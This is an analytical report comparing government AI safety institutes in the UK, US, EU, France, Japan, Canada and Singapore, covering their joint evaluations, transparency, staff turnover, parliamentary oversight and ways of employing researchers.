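This makes uplift a good subject for public comment. A statistician or a virologist can point out a flaw before companies start using the method in their own safety reports. One drawback is that AI companies have more staff to write comments than anyone else. Another is that the centre cannot finish before late February, when there will probably be newer models to test. But a method should last longer than a test result, so the delay matters less than it would for an evaluation.

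The UK institute more often publishes guidance as a paper or blog post, without a formal comment period. Both institutes belong to an international network of ten government bodies. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes how the network lists the practices its members agree on and the questions they have not settled. AISI published the network's latest list on 23 July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul.

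### How the joint reports have changed

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and model access, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They published their first joint report that November and a second, on OpenAI's o1, in December. Their July 2026 report on Kimi K3 looks very different from the first.

| | November 2024 | July 2026 |
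|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| When they tested it | Before release | Around its launch, before the weights were public |
| Subjects | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Hacking, including whether safeguards prevented it |
| Who did what | Each institute reported its own tests | The institutes reported their results together |
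| Format | A technical report of more than 40 pages, and a summary | A web page |
| Time from launch to publication | Four weeks | One week |
| Error bars | One standard error | 95 per cent confidence intervals |

The long report let readers see that some differences between models meant little. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the new model solved 13 of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges (32.5 per cent), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found the new model slightly ahead on apprentice-level tasks. Together, the results suggest that the models were about equally good at hacking.

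The 2026 report does not separate the two institutes' tests, so readers cannot compare the institutes in this way. It also covers less. UK AISI and CAISI explained that the way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a selection of tests, and that they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target on those tasks, while the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average. The report names GLM-5.2 as a comparison, but gives only a combined average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" on the simulated network.

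The institutes gained speed in return, since a 40-page report would probably have come out after the weights were released. The wider error bars are also an improvement, because readers often mistake one standard error for the full range of uncertainty. The institutes could have had both speed and detail by publishing a short warning in July and a full report, with each team's results, in the autumn.

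### Is the secrecy justified?

Critics of secrecy can point to the first joint report, in which the American team published its biology results and the British team wrote only that it was not publishing its own "at this time". Other scientists cannot repeat a test without its questions, and buyers cannot avoid the weakest model when a report leaves the models unnamed. Unless an institute lists its unpublished tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a result for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

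The institute replies in the Trends Report that it withholds the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". This is convincing for weapons questions and their answers, and for jailbreaks that still work. Withholding questions also has a scientific benefit, because developers cannot prepare a model for unpublished questions. NIST lists as an open question whether publishing tests helps or restricts later testing. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST's own solution is to grade models on data that it keeps exclusive.

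The UK institute publishes some attack methods. In February 2026 it released a paper on *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique for getting past the best-defended AI systems. It presumably warned the companies first and judged that the paper would help defenders more than attackers. Publication weakens any general claim that sharing attack methods is unsafe, and suggests that the institute decides case by case.

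Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend than secrecy about the tests. The June 2026 order that set up secret American tests of hacking ability also created a category of "trusted partners". In a published proposal, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticised the lack of established criteria for becoming one and called on NIST to publish criteria, which would tell an attacker nothing useful.

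The UK institute could apply the same principle by publishing a list of every model it tests, with the date and subject of each test, whether it has released the results, and whether the developer asked for changes. It could delay entries for unreleased models. The list would reveal no dangerous information, but it would show whether bad results tend to stay private.

### Answering to Parliament

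Select committees, the groups of MPs who examine the government's work, can hear evidence in private, so MPs can learn some things that the public cannot. This gives them a particular reason to question a body that withholds so much.

In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. Almost two months later, on 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne, complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week" and that the institute had then proposed a date in the autumn recess, when MPs are away at party conferences (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September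 and sent a copy to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

The delay looks more like disorganisation than concealment. The institute changed directors in August and was moving between departments, and the committee sent its request before de Zoete arrived. But the institute published a joint report with the Americans that July and an incident report soon afterwards, so it could still have answered the committee's letter. It is unclear whether the meeting took place before the committee published its report on AI in November.

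Even a private meeting with that committee would not give MPs access to the institute's most secret work. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material from agencies such as GCHQ, but there is no public sign that it examines the institute. The MPs who are supposed to hold the institute to account may therefore be unable to see the biology results it keeps from the public.

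## Do the researchers stay, and where do they go?

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre publishes how many of its researchers leave each year or how long they stay. Several of their best-known people have left or moved to part-time roles, but most did not take jobs at AI companies, and none is known to have left for more money. The US government reportedly prepared to fire most of the centre's staff in early 2025, though its researchers seem to have kept their jobs.

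### Figures for a department, not an institute

The closest British figures cover the whole of the institute's former parent department. DSIT (2026) reported that 12.8 per cent of its core staff left the department in the year to March 2026, including 6.3 per cent who left the civil service altogether. About half of the leavers therefore moved to another government job, as Ollie Ilott and Adam Beaumont both did later in 2026. Across the whole civil service, 7.1 per cent of staff had left government employment a year earlier.

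These figures are a poor guide to the institute, which had about 200 of the department's roughly 3,650 core staff. Losing 60 people in a year would have put the institute in serious trouble, but would have accounted for less than two percentage points of the department's 12.8 per cent.

That year, 33 of the department's staff also applied for approval to take an outside job. The department approved all of them, 12 with conditions, but its count does not show how many worked at the institute or which employers they joined. The government's internal auditors warned that the departure of experienced staff had made controls less stable, but they too were describing the department as a whole.

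No parliamentary answer or audit seems to give a turnover rate, a vacancy rate or an average length of service for the institute's technical staff. Job adverts don't help much, because an institute with few open posts may have kept its staff or may have run out of money to replace those who left.

The Civil Service Commission's 2025 list of people hired by exception suggests when some of the institute's staff might leave. The institute reported 15 appointments between April and October 2025, six of them on one day in October, and each was for 24 months. If the terms began at about the time they were reported, all 15 will end between spring and autumn 2027 unless the Commission approves extensions. The number of those 15 people still at the institute in 2028 would be much better evidence of whether staff stay than anything available now.

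### Where the senior people went

| Person | Main role | Change | Stated reason | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | UK research director | Date not public | None found | University of Oxford, where he already worked |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK chief scientist | Left in 2026 | Family | A new alignment nonprofit; still a UK adviser |
| Jade Leung | UK chief technology officer | Stepped back in September 2026 | Personal circumstances | Part-time government roles and a Stanford fellowship |
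| Elizabeth Kelly | US director | Left in February 2025 | None found | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety | Adviser by September 2026 | To improve safety oversight at OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit board |

Gal already held a teaching fellowship at an Oxford college when the 2023 taskforce chose him as its first research director, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* lists him as an associate professor and head of a machine learning research group, so he hardly counts as having left for another employer. The institute calls him a former research director but does not seem to have announced when or why he left the role.

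Irving accepted his job at the institute in December 2023, started the following April and stayed about two years. In *Reflections on AISI* he called it "my favourite job to date" and said he had "mixed feelings" about moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He said he planned to start a nonprofit, not yet named, that would try several approaches to alignment because no single one was likely to work.

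Leung still works for the government, but less than she did. Her fellowship is at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre, according to the Cabinet Office.

Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped create the UK's AI Safety Institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

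Kelly announced her departure from the US centre a year after her appointment. Under her, the centre had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. That job is about how AI can benefit people and may have little to do with safety testing.

Sources conflict on Christiano's role at the centre. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, described him as a technical adviser by June 2026, but Transformer still called him the centre's head of AI safety in July. On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense, but the OpenAI Foundation said that he "is" a senior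 adviser at the centre and would take no part in its work related to OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

The Foundation is more likely to be right, because it would have had to agree these conditions with him. The difference may not matter much to the centre. It had hired Christiano to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He stayed longer than several directors, but by September he could no longer take part in any of this testing, which is the centre's main work.

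### The 2025 cuts at NIST

In February 2025 the Trump administration was firing probationary employees, who have little job protection, across the government. The US centre was especially exposed because it was barely a year old, and Axios (2025) reported that most of its staff were still on probation.

On 19 February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of a programme to bring chip manufacturing to America. Axios described the centre as "gutted". Fortune (2025) put NIST's total staff at roughly 3,400 and called the centre "effectively done for".

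The firings on 3 March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff, 42 of them from the chip offices and none of them technical, according to Axios (2025). The centre's researchers therefore seem to have kept their jobs in that round, though the centre may have lost some administrative or policy staff.

NIST nevertheless lost 17 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to federal personnel data reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). More than 700 people left, only about 80 of them through a scheme that paid employees for several months after they agreed to resign. The data show no formal layoffs at NIST. Even after subtracting the 73 people fired in March, more than 500 must have left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a contract.

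A hiring freeze that began in January 2025 and was still in force a year later made it harder to replace the lost staff. New recruits made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined. The US centre advertised for technical staff in February 2026, so it must have had an exemption or found another way to hire during the freeze.

No one has published a count of how many of the centre's own people left. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which sets and tests computing standards, lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is almost a quarter of its staff. Its director, Kevin Stine, promised to put enough money and people into critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, which probably gave AI testing more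 protection than most of NIST's work had.

The centre evidently kept enough staff to publish a long evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. But a threat of firings can lead people to leave even if it is never carried out. A researcher who reads that the government is about to fire the whole team will probably start answering recruiters' emails. Axios also pointed out that technical staff who lose a government job may not want to come back, because private employers want their skills.

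### Why do they leave?

Pay was probably not the main reason the senior people left. Only one of the five, Kelly, seems to have taken a staff job at an AI company, where they could earn several times as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the UK institute with attracting leading technical people despite its lower salaries, though it is easier to accept a lower salary than to stay on one. People who leave for money also seldom say so, and pay may matter more to a young engineer renting in London than to Irving, Leung and Christiano, who had all worked at AI companies before and may have been able to afford to ignore it.

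The effect of fixed-term contracts is harder to judge. Irving and Rajkumar each stayed about two years, the usual length of an appointment by exception, but Irving gave a different reason for leaving and Rajkumar had entered government before the institute existed. Contracts probably matter more for less senior staff. A permanent employee who is fairly content can stay for years without ever deciding to, while someone on a 24-month contract has to start thinking about the next job well before it ends. AI companies can make an offer while the institute is still asking permission to extend the contract.

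Political change explains more departures in Washington than in London. Kelly left weeks after Trump took office, the White House apparently forced out Collin Burns, and Axios described Chris Fall's resignation after three months as abrupt. In Britain, Leung worked under both Conservative and Labour governments, and Irving had decided to leave before Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the institute's department.

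Burnham's reorganisation could still unsettle people who have stayed. In July 2026 Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that reorganisations like this take 12 months, which is "an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reported. He asked the government to make sure the institute kept its momentum. In reply, the minister emphasised Kanishka Narayan's new role as AI minister in the cabinet, but did not tell researchers who would approve next year's budget.

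Family and location are the best-supported explanation for Irving's departure, and perhaps for Leung's, although "personal circumstances" could mean almost anything. The UK institute is likely to keep facing this problem because it recruits from abroad, so more of its staff have parents, partners or old friends thousands of miles away. It lets staff work from seven British cities and occasionally from abroad, but that would not have let Irving live in California.

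Researchers also leave to do research elsewhere, though not necessarily on the largest models. Irving accepts that some experiments are easiest inside an AI company, but he chose a nonprofit because he thinks companies' safety teams consider too narrow a range of strategies. He also wanted to focus on alignment, which had been only a small part of his advisory work.

Christiano wanted influence over a company that builds frontier models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and called these figures subjective. He did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but believed that developers could do a lot without waiting for governments. Somebody with that view may reasonably decide that a seat on OpenAI's safety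 committee is more useful than a job testing models at a centre with no power to stop their release. Better pay or a longer contract would probably not have changed his mind.

### Is turnover a loss?

When an experienced tester leaves, an institute loses unwritten knowledge, such as why the team rejected an obvious test or which engineer at a company will answer a question honestly. After a group leader and about ten other people left NIST's computer security division, a former Homeland Security official told Cybersecurity Dive that its research would suffer from "a loss of critical institutional knowledge". NIST's encryption team had cut its backlog of products waiting for approval to about six months, but its manager told an advisory board that the team did this "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would otherwise be shorter, CyberScoop reported.

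The loss from a departure is greatest in secret work. A biologist with developed vetting who leaves the UK institute is much harder to replace than a software engineer working on open research, because the new biologist needs the same clearance.

An institute where nobody ever left would gradually lose touch with the systems it was testing, because some knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a company in 2023 knows how people trained models that year. The UK institute receives no information about how companies train their top models, so regularly hiring from those companies may be one of the few ways it can keep its general understanding current, even though recruits cannot reveal their former employers' secrets.

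Researchers who leave can also be useful in their new jobs. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said that Christiano's government work on AI safety would strengthen the board's oversight. Irving's nonprofit could do research that neither a company nor the government would choose. Christ Church's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Oxford, the institute and the research group EleutherAI, with Gal as senior author. The researchers filtered harmful knowledge out of a model's training data to make it harder for people who later downloaded the model to retrain it for dangerous purposes.

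Nobody has shown that former government testers make AI companies safer, and a company may value them partly because they know how government officials think. The benefits of staff moving on also depend on whether the institute can replace them. The UK institute grew to more than 100 technical staff while some of its leaders were leaving, so it has evidently recruited people faster than it lost them. The US centre was not hiring for any of its teams in autumn 2026. Until that changes, each person who leaves for a company or a nonprofit makes the centre smaller, however much good they do elsewhere.

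### What the institutes do to keep people

The UK institute cannot match company pay, so it competes by offering computing power, early access to models, research freedom and chances to publish. It also promises that talented people will "own important problems early", which may appeal to someone who would otherwise be one of several thousand employees at a large AI company. Irving said that researchers at the institute have unusual access to senior decision makers.

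The practical benefits are closer to those of a good ordinary employer. The AI Security Institute gives staff five days a year for learning, money for courses and conferences, three days for volunteering, and parental leave, some of it paid. Most of these promises appear on a recruitment page. No published evidence shows which benefits persuade people to stay for a third year.

The institute also keeps some people on after they leave full-time work. Irving continues as an adviser and has offered to help recruit his successor, and Leung remains as vice-chair. This costs little and keeps their knowledge available, but an adviser on another continent cannot check a doubtful result the same afternoon. It also works only if the new job does not conflict with the old one. Irving might have to step aside if his nonprofit applied for a grant from the institute's Alignment Project. Christiano has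 had to give up far more. He cannot take part in any tests, which leaves little for a technical adviser at a testing centre to do.

In Washington, most of the advice about keeping staff has come from outside the administration. In February 2025, Kevin Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* argued that the planned layoffs would weaken the government's knowledge of AI and probably delay Trump's own AI goals. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Joe Biden, told Axios that even if Trump and Howard Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep the technical staff and add to them, because they were nonpartisan and could carry it out. NIST kept its technical staff in the March firings, but the centre has since gone through two more directors and stopped hiring.

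## How have other governments combined researchers and officials?

The other institutes differ mainly in who employs the researchers. The European Union hires them into the office that enforces its AI law. France and Japan rely mostly on people who already work for public laboratories and agencies. Canada and Singapore place much of the research in universities and independent institutes, while officials run the programmes. All five belong to an international network that gives the smaller bodies tests and methods they would struggle to develop alone.

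### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the British and American institutes, it has legal powers over developers. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers, require changes and impose sanctions.

The Commission began using these powers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The office had spent the previous year discussing compliance with developers but could not enforce the rules. Companies with models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

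Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, took charge of the AI Office when the Commission set it up in 2024, according to *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024). She is an economist with two doctorates. IHI's biography *Lucilla SIOLI*, which mentions a strategy launched in October 2025, still lists her as director.

The AI Office's safety unit is the one most involved with frontier models. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had enough experts to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

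The Commission took a long time to find leaders for these researchers. The safety unit had no head for its first 18 months, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the office still had no lead scientific adviser a year after applications closed.

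That adviser was supposed to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and work closely with the safety unit, according to a job advert quoted by Euronews (2025). The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the Commission for searching inside the EU institutions, arguing that a highly qualified AI scientist was very unlikely to be working there. The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced his appointment as enforcement was beginning.

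So the two managers come from policy and the most senior scientist advises them, much as Geoffrey Irving did at the UK institute.

The office has had more success hiring researchers below that level. It recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But hiring took months, and a citizenship rule excluded many candidates. The UK institute has more freedom over how quickly it hires and which nationalities it accepts.

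The office is now recruiting 40 more people on contract, including technology specialists, legal officers and paralegals. Forkast puts the new total at about 165, but this seems to start from an older figure of 125. Adding 40 to Virkkunen's figure gives at least 180, if nobody leaves. Even that may be too few, since the research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the present size of the safety unit.

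The Brussels team includes lawyers because a test there can lead to a penalty. When a researcher in London finds a fault, the developer can choose not to fix it. In Brussels, the same finding could become evidence in a case against the developer, whose lawyers would examine how the researcher ran the test. Researchers and officials therefore have to agree on the method before testing starts, because they cannot easily correct it later.

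The EU has no ministers, so the nearest equivalent is Virkkunen, who answers to the European Parliament for the office. Results presumably reach her through Sioli and the department above the office. National governments also get information and advice through a board with a representative from every member state. In June 2026 the Commission added a panel of 60 independent scientists, who serve for two years and focus on general-purpose models (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel gives the office access to specialists who wouldn't apply for a Commission job, but they are advisers and can't replace full-time testers.

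The office also has conflicting aims. Judging by their names, four of its six units mainly promote AI research or its use, and Sioli is responsible for both promotion and enforcement. A strict decision against a European developer could hurt a company that another part of her office is trying to help.

### France's existing laboratories

France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in early 2025 by bringing together four bodies that already existed:

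- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computing
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help to regulate digital companies.

Campus France describes INESIA's mission as bringing such bodies together. It is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which belongs to the economy ministry. The researchers stay with their own employers.

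This let France start with experienced people. LNE (2025) reports that it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had evaluated over 1,500 systems. Agnes Delaborde, who runs its AI evaluation department, had a team of 15 engineers and PhDs in April 2025, plus visiting students and postdocs, according to SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025). She had worked at France's national research centre and the Sorbonne. A new institute would need a year or two to recruit a team like that.

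That experience only partly prepares LNE for frontier models. It had tested robots and systems that process language and images, most of which were probably built for a narrow purpose. Checking whether a translation system makes mistakes is very different from finding out whether a general-purpose model can break into a company's network. ANSSI knows much more about such attacks, so the value of INESIA depends on whether LNE and ANSSI test models together.

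On paper, results have a short route to the prime minister. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the agency as a prime minister's service under the authority of the head of the General Secretariat, which also helps lead INESIA. A serious finding about hacking could probably take the same route as any other ANSSI warning. A finding about the reliability of an industrial system would more naturally go to the economy ministry.

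Having two leaders and four separate organisations could slow INESIA down when they disagree about what to test. Japan's institute has a similar design, and its officials have written unusually frankly about running it.

### Japan's borrowed staff

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body supervised by two parts of the government. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, along with five public research and technology bodies.

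The head of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), Akiko Murakami, spent two decades at IBM Japan, first in its research laboratory and then in software development. The institute discloses that Murakami is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo (J-AISI, 2026). This part-time arrangement let the government recruit an experienced executive without matching a full private salary. It also means the head of a public testing body works for a company that uses AI, although Sompo does not compete with the developers of frontier models.

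J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. Some also had jobs at the Information-technology Promotion Agency or the research institute RIKEN. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares this with about 200 people at the UK institute and 60 at the US centre. The report gives 60 for the EU AI Office, less than half of the Commission's own figure. It may have counted only some of the staff or used an old number.

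In the same report, J-AISI said that limits on civil servants' pay worsened a worldwide shortage of AI experts. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, so one member may not be allowed to read a document that another can read freely. It added that several layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly.

Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, was blunter:

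- J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself.
- It used the national laboratories' results but could not direct their work.
- It did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate attempts to influence people.
- As a result, it produced only guides for companies.

J-AISI had written that "we developed" an open-source testing tool in September 2025. The Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had paid NEC and other firms to develop a tool, apparently the same one, and released it under its own name. The Cabinet Office had a reason to be harsh, because it was arguing for more money and staff. But the two accounts agree that J-AISI's main problem was its dependence on people it did not control.

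(The same plan compares Japan's institute with others and lists Austin Mayron as head of the US centre. Mayron was therefore probably in charge for at least part of the gap between Elizabeth Kelly and Collin Burns.)

In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to expand J-AISI towards 200 people, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office then set targets of 60 people within about a year and 100 within three. The government also provided ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget, 23 times the amount in the previous year's.

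J-AISI planned to hire mainly researchers and engineers, and the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years. Three would handle administration, three would work on AI security, and five would work on guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics. The other two would work with foreign institutes and study how people use AI. Many of the officials in Tokyo will therefore be temporary, whereas in London most officials have permanent posts and the researchers are often temporary. The officials on loan will take useful knowledge back to their ministries, but J-AISI will have to keep explaining its work to new people.

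The governing party also wanted J-AISI to be able to pay experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. Without higher pay, the target of 200 looks very ambitious.

J-AISI advises the government through several committees. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under Murakami decides on projects. An AI headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of all the ministers, sits above them. The Cabinet Office's draft national plan called for a mechanism to ensure that test results lead to changes in rules, guidelines and ministries' own practices, which suggests that the existing committees did not do this reliably. The cabinet approved the final plan on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

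### Research outside government in Canada and Singapore

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024, funds research and informs policy but has no power to regulate. The government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy. Part of the money helps three independent AI institutes, in Toronto, Montréal and Edmonton, hire staff scientists, according to The Logic. The scientists work for those institutes, so they don't have to become civil servants.

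The research programme's co-directors, according to CIFAR, are Nicolas Papernot, who works on AI at the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montréal. Nine other people sat on its research council when it began in 2025, drawn from the AI institutes, a university and the National Research Council, the government's research body (Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Researchers therefore have much more say over what to study than they would in a ministry.

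*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. The projects ranged from detecting foreign interference to studying the safety of chemistry laboratories that AI runs with little human help. Such work could be very useful in a few years, but few of these researchers could test a new model and brief a minister on it in the same week. Their results presumably reach ministers through officials who read the research and turn it into policy options.

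Timing is another difficulty. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes the projects starting just as governments were becoming more interested in using AI than in its risks. An academic grant can continue for a few years after government priorities change, but it then needs to be renewed.

Singapore divides the work between a government agency and a university centre. The agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is in overall charge, develops policy and deals with other countries. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) leads the technical work with IMDA's help. Singapore made this existing centre its AI Safety Institute, and NTU expects it to provide "science-based input" to the country's AI governance.

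IMDA is therefore the link between the university's researchers and ministers. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) places the agency in a group with the digital ministry and the National Research Foundation. IMDA and the foundation also fund the centre, so the people who report its results to the government help decide whether it gets more money. That gives the researchers a good reason to study what officials need, and perhaps to avoid results that officials won't like.

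Singapore AISI's *About Us* mentions a $50 million grant, but that figure overstates the institute's funding. The grant began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also pays for work on data sharing and other kinds of digital trust. The centre also aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust, which is a target for the whole field and not a count of the institute's staff.

Singapore has focused its small team on gaps left by larger institutes. It tests whether models stay safe in Asian languages and cultures, and studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. A bilingual team in Singapore can find faults that an English-speaking team in London would probably miss, even with far more computing power.

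### What small institutes can borrow

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It first met in November 2024, at the initiative of the US, and was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members agreed on the current name in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK now coordinates the network.

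Joint tests are the most practical benefit. Several institutes run similar tests in their own languages and compare the results, so a country that can test only one or two languages gets results for many. The network published reports on its second and third exercises in July 2025. The third covered AI agents, and its testers used Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing tool.

Smaller groups have continued this work:

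| Partners | What they tested |
|---|---|
| Singapore and Japan | Translating local safety tests into other languages |
| Singapore and Canada | Whether AI models that mark other models' answers are consistent across languages |
| Singapore and South Korea | Whether AI agents leak private data during routine tasks |

The test with Canada is relevant to anyone who uses AI to mark tests. If the marking model is more lenient in Malay than in English, a chatbot will look safer in Malay than it is. An institute that knows this can have people check more of the Malay answers.

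Members also share skills. In October 2026 the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, where 30 people from the two countries spent two days on subjects such as attacking models that handle both images and text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). Japan also wants to use the network to learn about AI incidents abroad that its normal channels miss.

Canada has used the UK institute's Alignment Project to fund Canadian researchers. CIFAR put C$1 million into the project, which paid for four Canadian projects at up to C$165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Canada did not have to set up its own alignment fund, and its researchers joined a much larger group.

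The UK shares its methods as well as its money. In July 2026, the UK institute published a list of agreed practices for the network, which was probably the advice on evaluating models that Liz Kendall had promised for that month. The list helps a small institute avoid mistakes that others have made, such as running a test without deciding what it is for. Together with free software such as Inspect, it could save a new team months of work.

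In October the UK institute also published guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). It is unclear whether this was related to Kendall's promise, but small institutes could still use the guidance to decide what to ask a developer.

A small institute cannot borrow access to unreleased models in the same way, because developers decide who sees them. J-AISI signed its own agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information and develop tests. Two months later, Japan's governing party still listed testing frontier models before release as a goal, so the agreement had probably not secured such testing. Members of the network also cannot easily share secret knowledge about weapons, because not all of them exchange intelligence with one another.

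### Comparing the three designs

Japan's Cabinet Office also sorts these countries into three groups, but puts France with the EU because both emphasise rules. That grouping is reasonable for comparing policies, but France belongs with Japan when comparing how researchers and officials work together, because France's researchers work for several existing bodies.

Japan is now moving towards the British approach by hiring its own technical staff, which is the best evidence that coordination alone was not enough. But the EU's long search for a scientific adviser shows that finding suitable people for government jobs can take a long time. A small country might do best to start with its existing laboratories, as France did, and hire a few testers of its own for urgent work.

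The table marks each entry E if it rests mainly on evidence and J if it is mainly a judgement.

| | Researchers in a government office (EU) | Existing public bodies (France, Japan) | Universities and independent institutes (Canada, Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of hiring | Slow, especially for senior posts (E) | Quick start with existing staff in France (E); slow growth in Japan because of pay limits (E) | Probably quick, because the employers use their own hiring rules (J) |
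| Independence | Strong towards companies, because of its legal powers (E); weaker towards the Commission (J) | Moderate, because the laboratories have their own reputations but ministries set the priorities (J) | Strong in Canada, where researchers help to choose the topics (J); weaker in Singapore, where IMDA also funds the work (J) |
| Closeness to ministers | Close, since a commissioner answers for the office (E) | Close in France for security findings (J); several committees away in Japan (E) | Distant, because officials pass on the results (J) |
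| Exposure to political change | Fairly low, because changing its main powers requires new law (J) | High in Japan, where one prime minister's order changed the institute's size and purpose (E); probably lower in France (J) | Low during a grant, high when it ends (J) |
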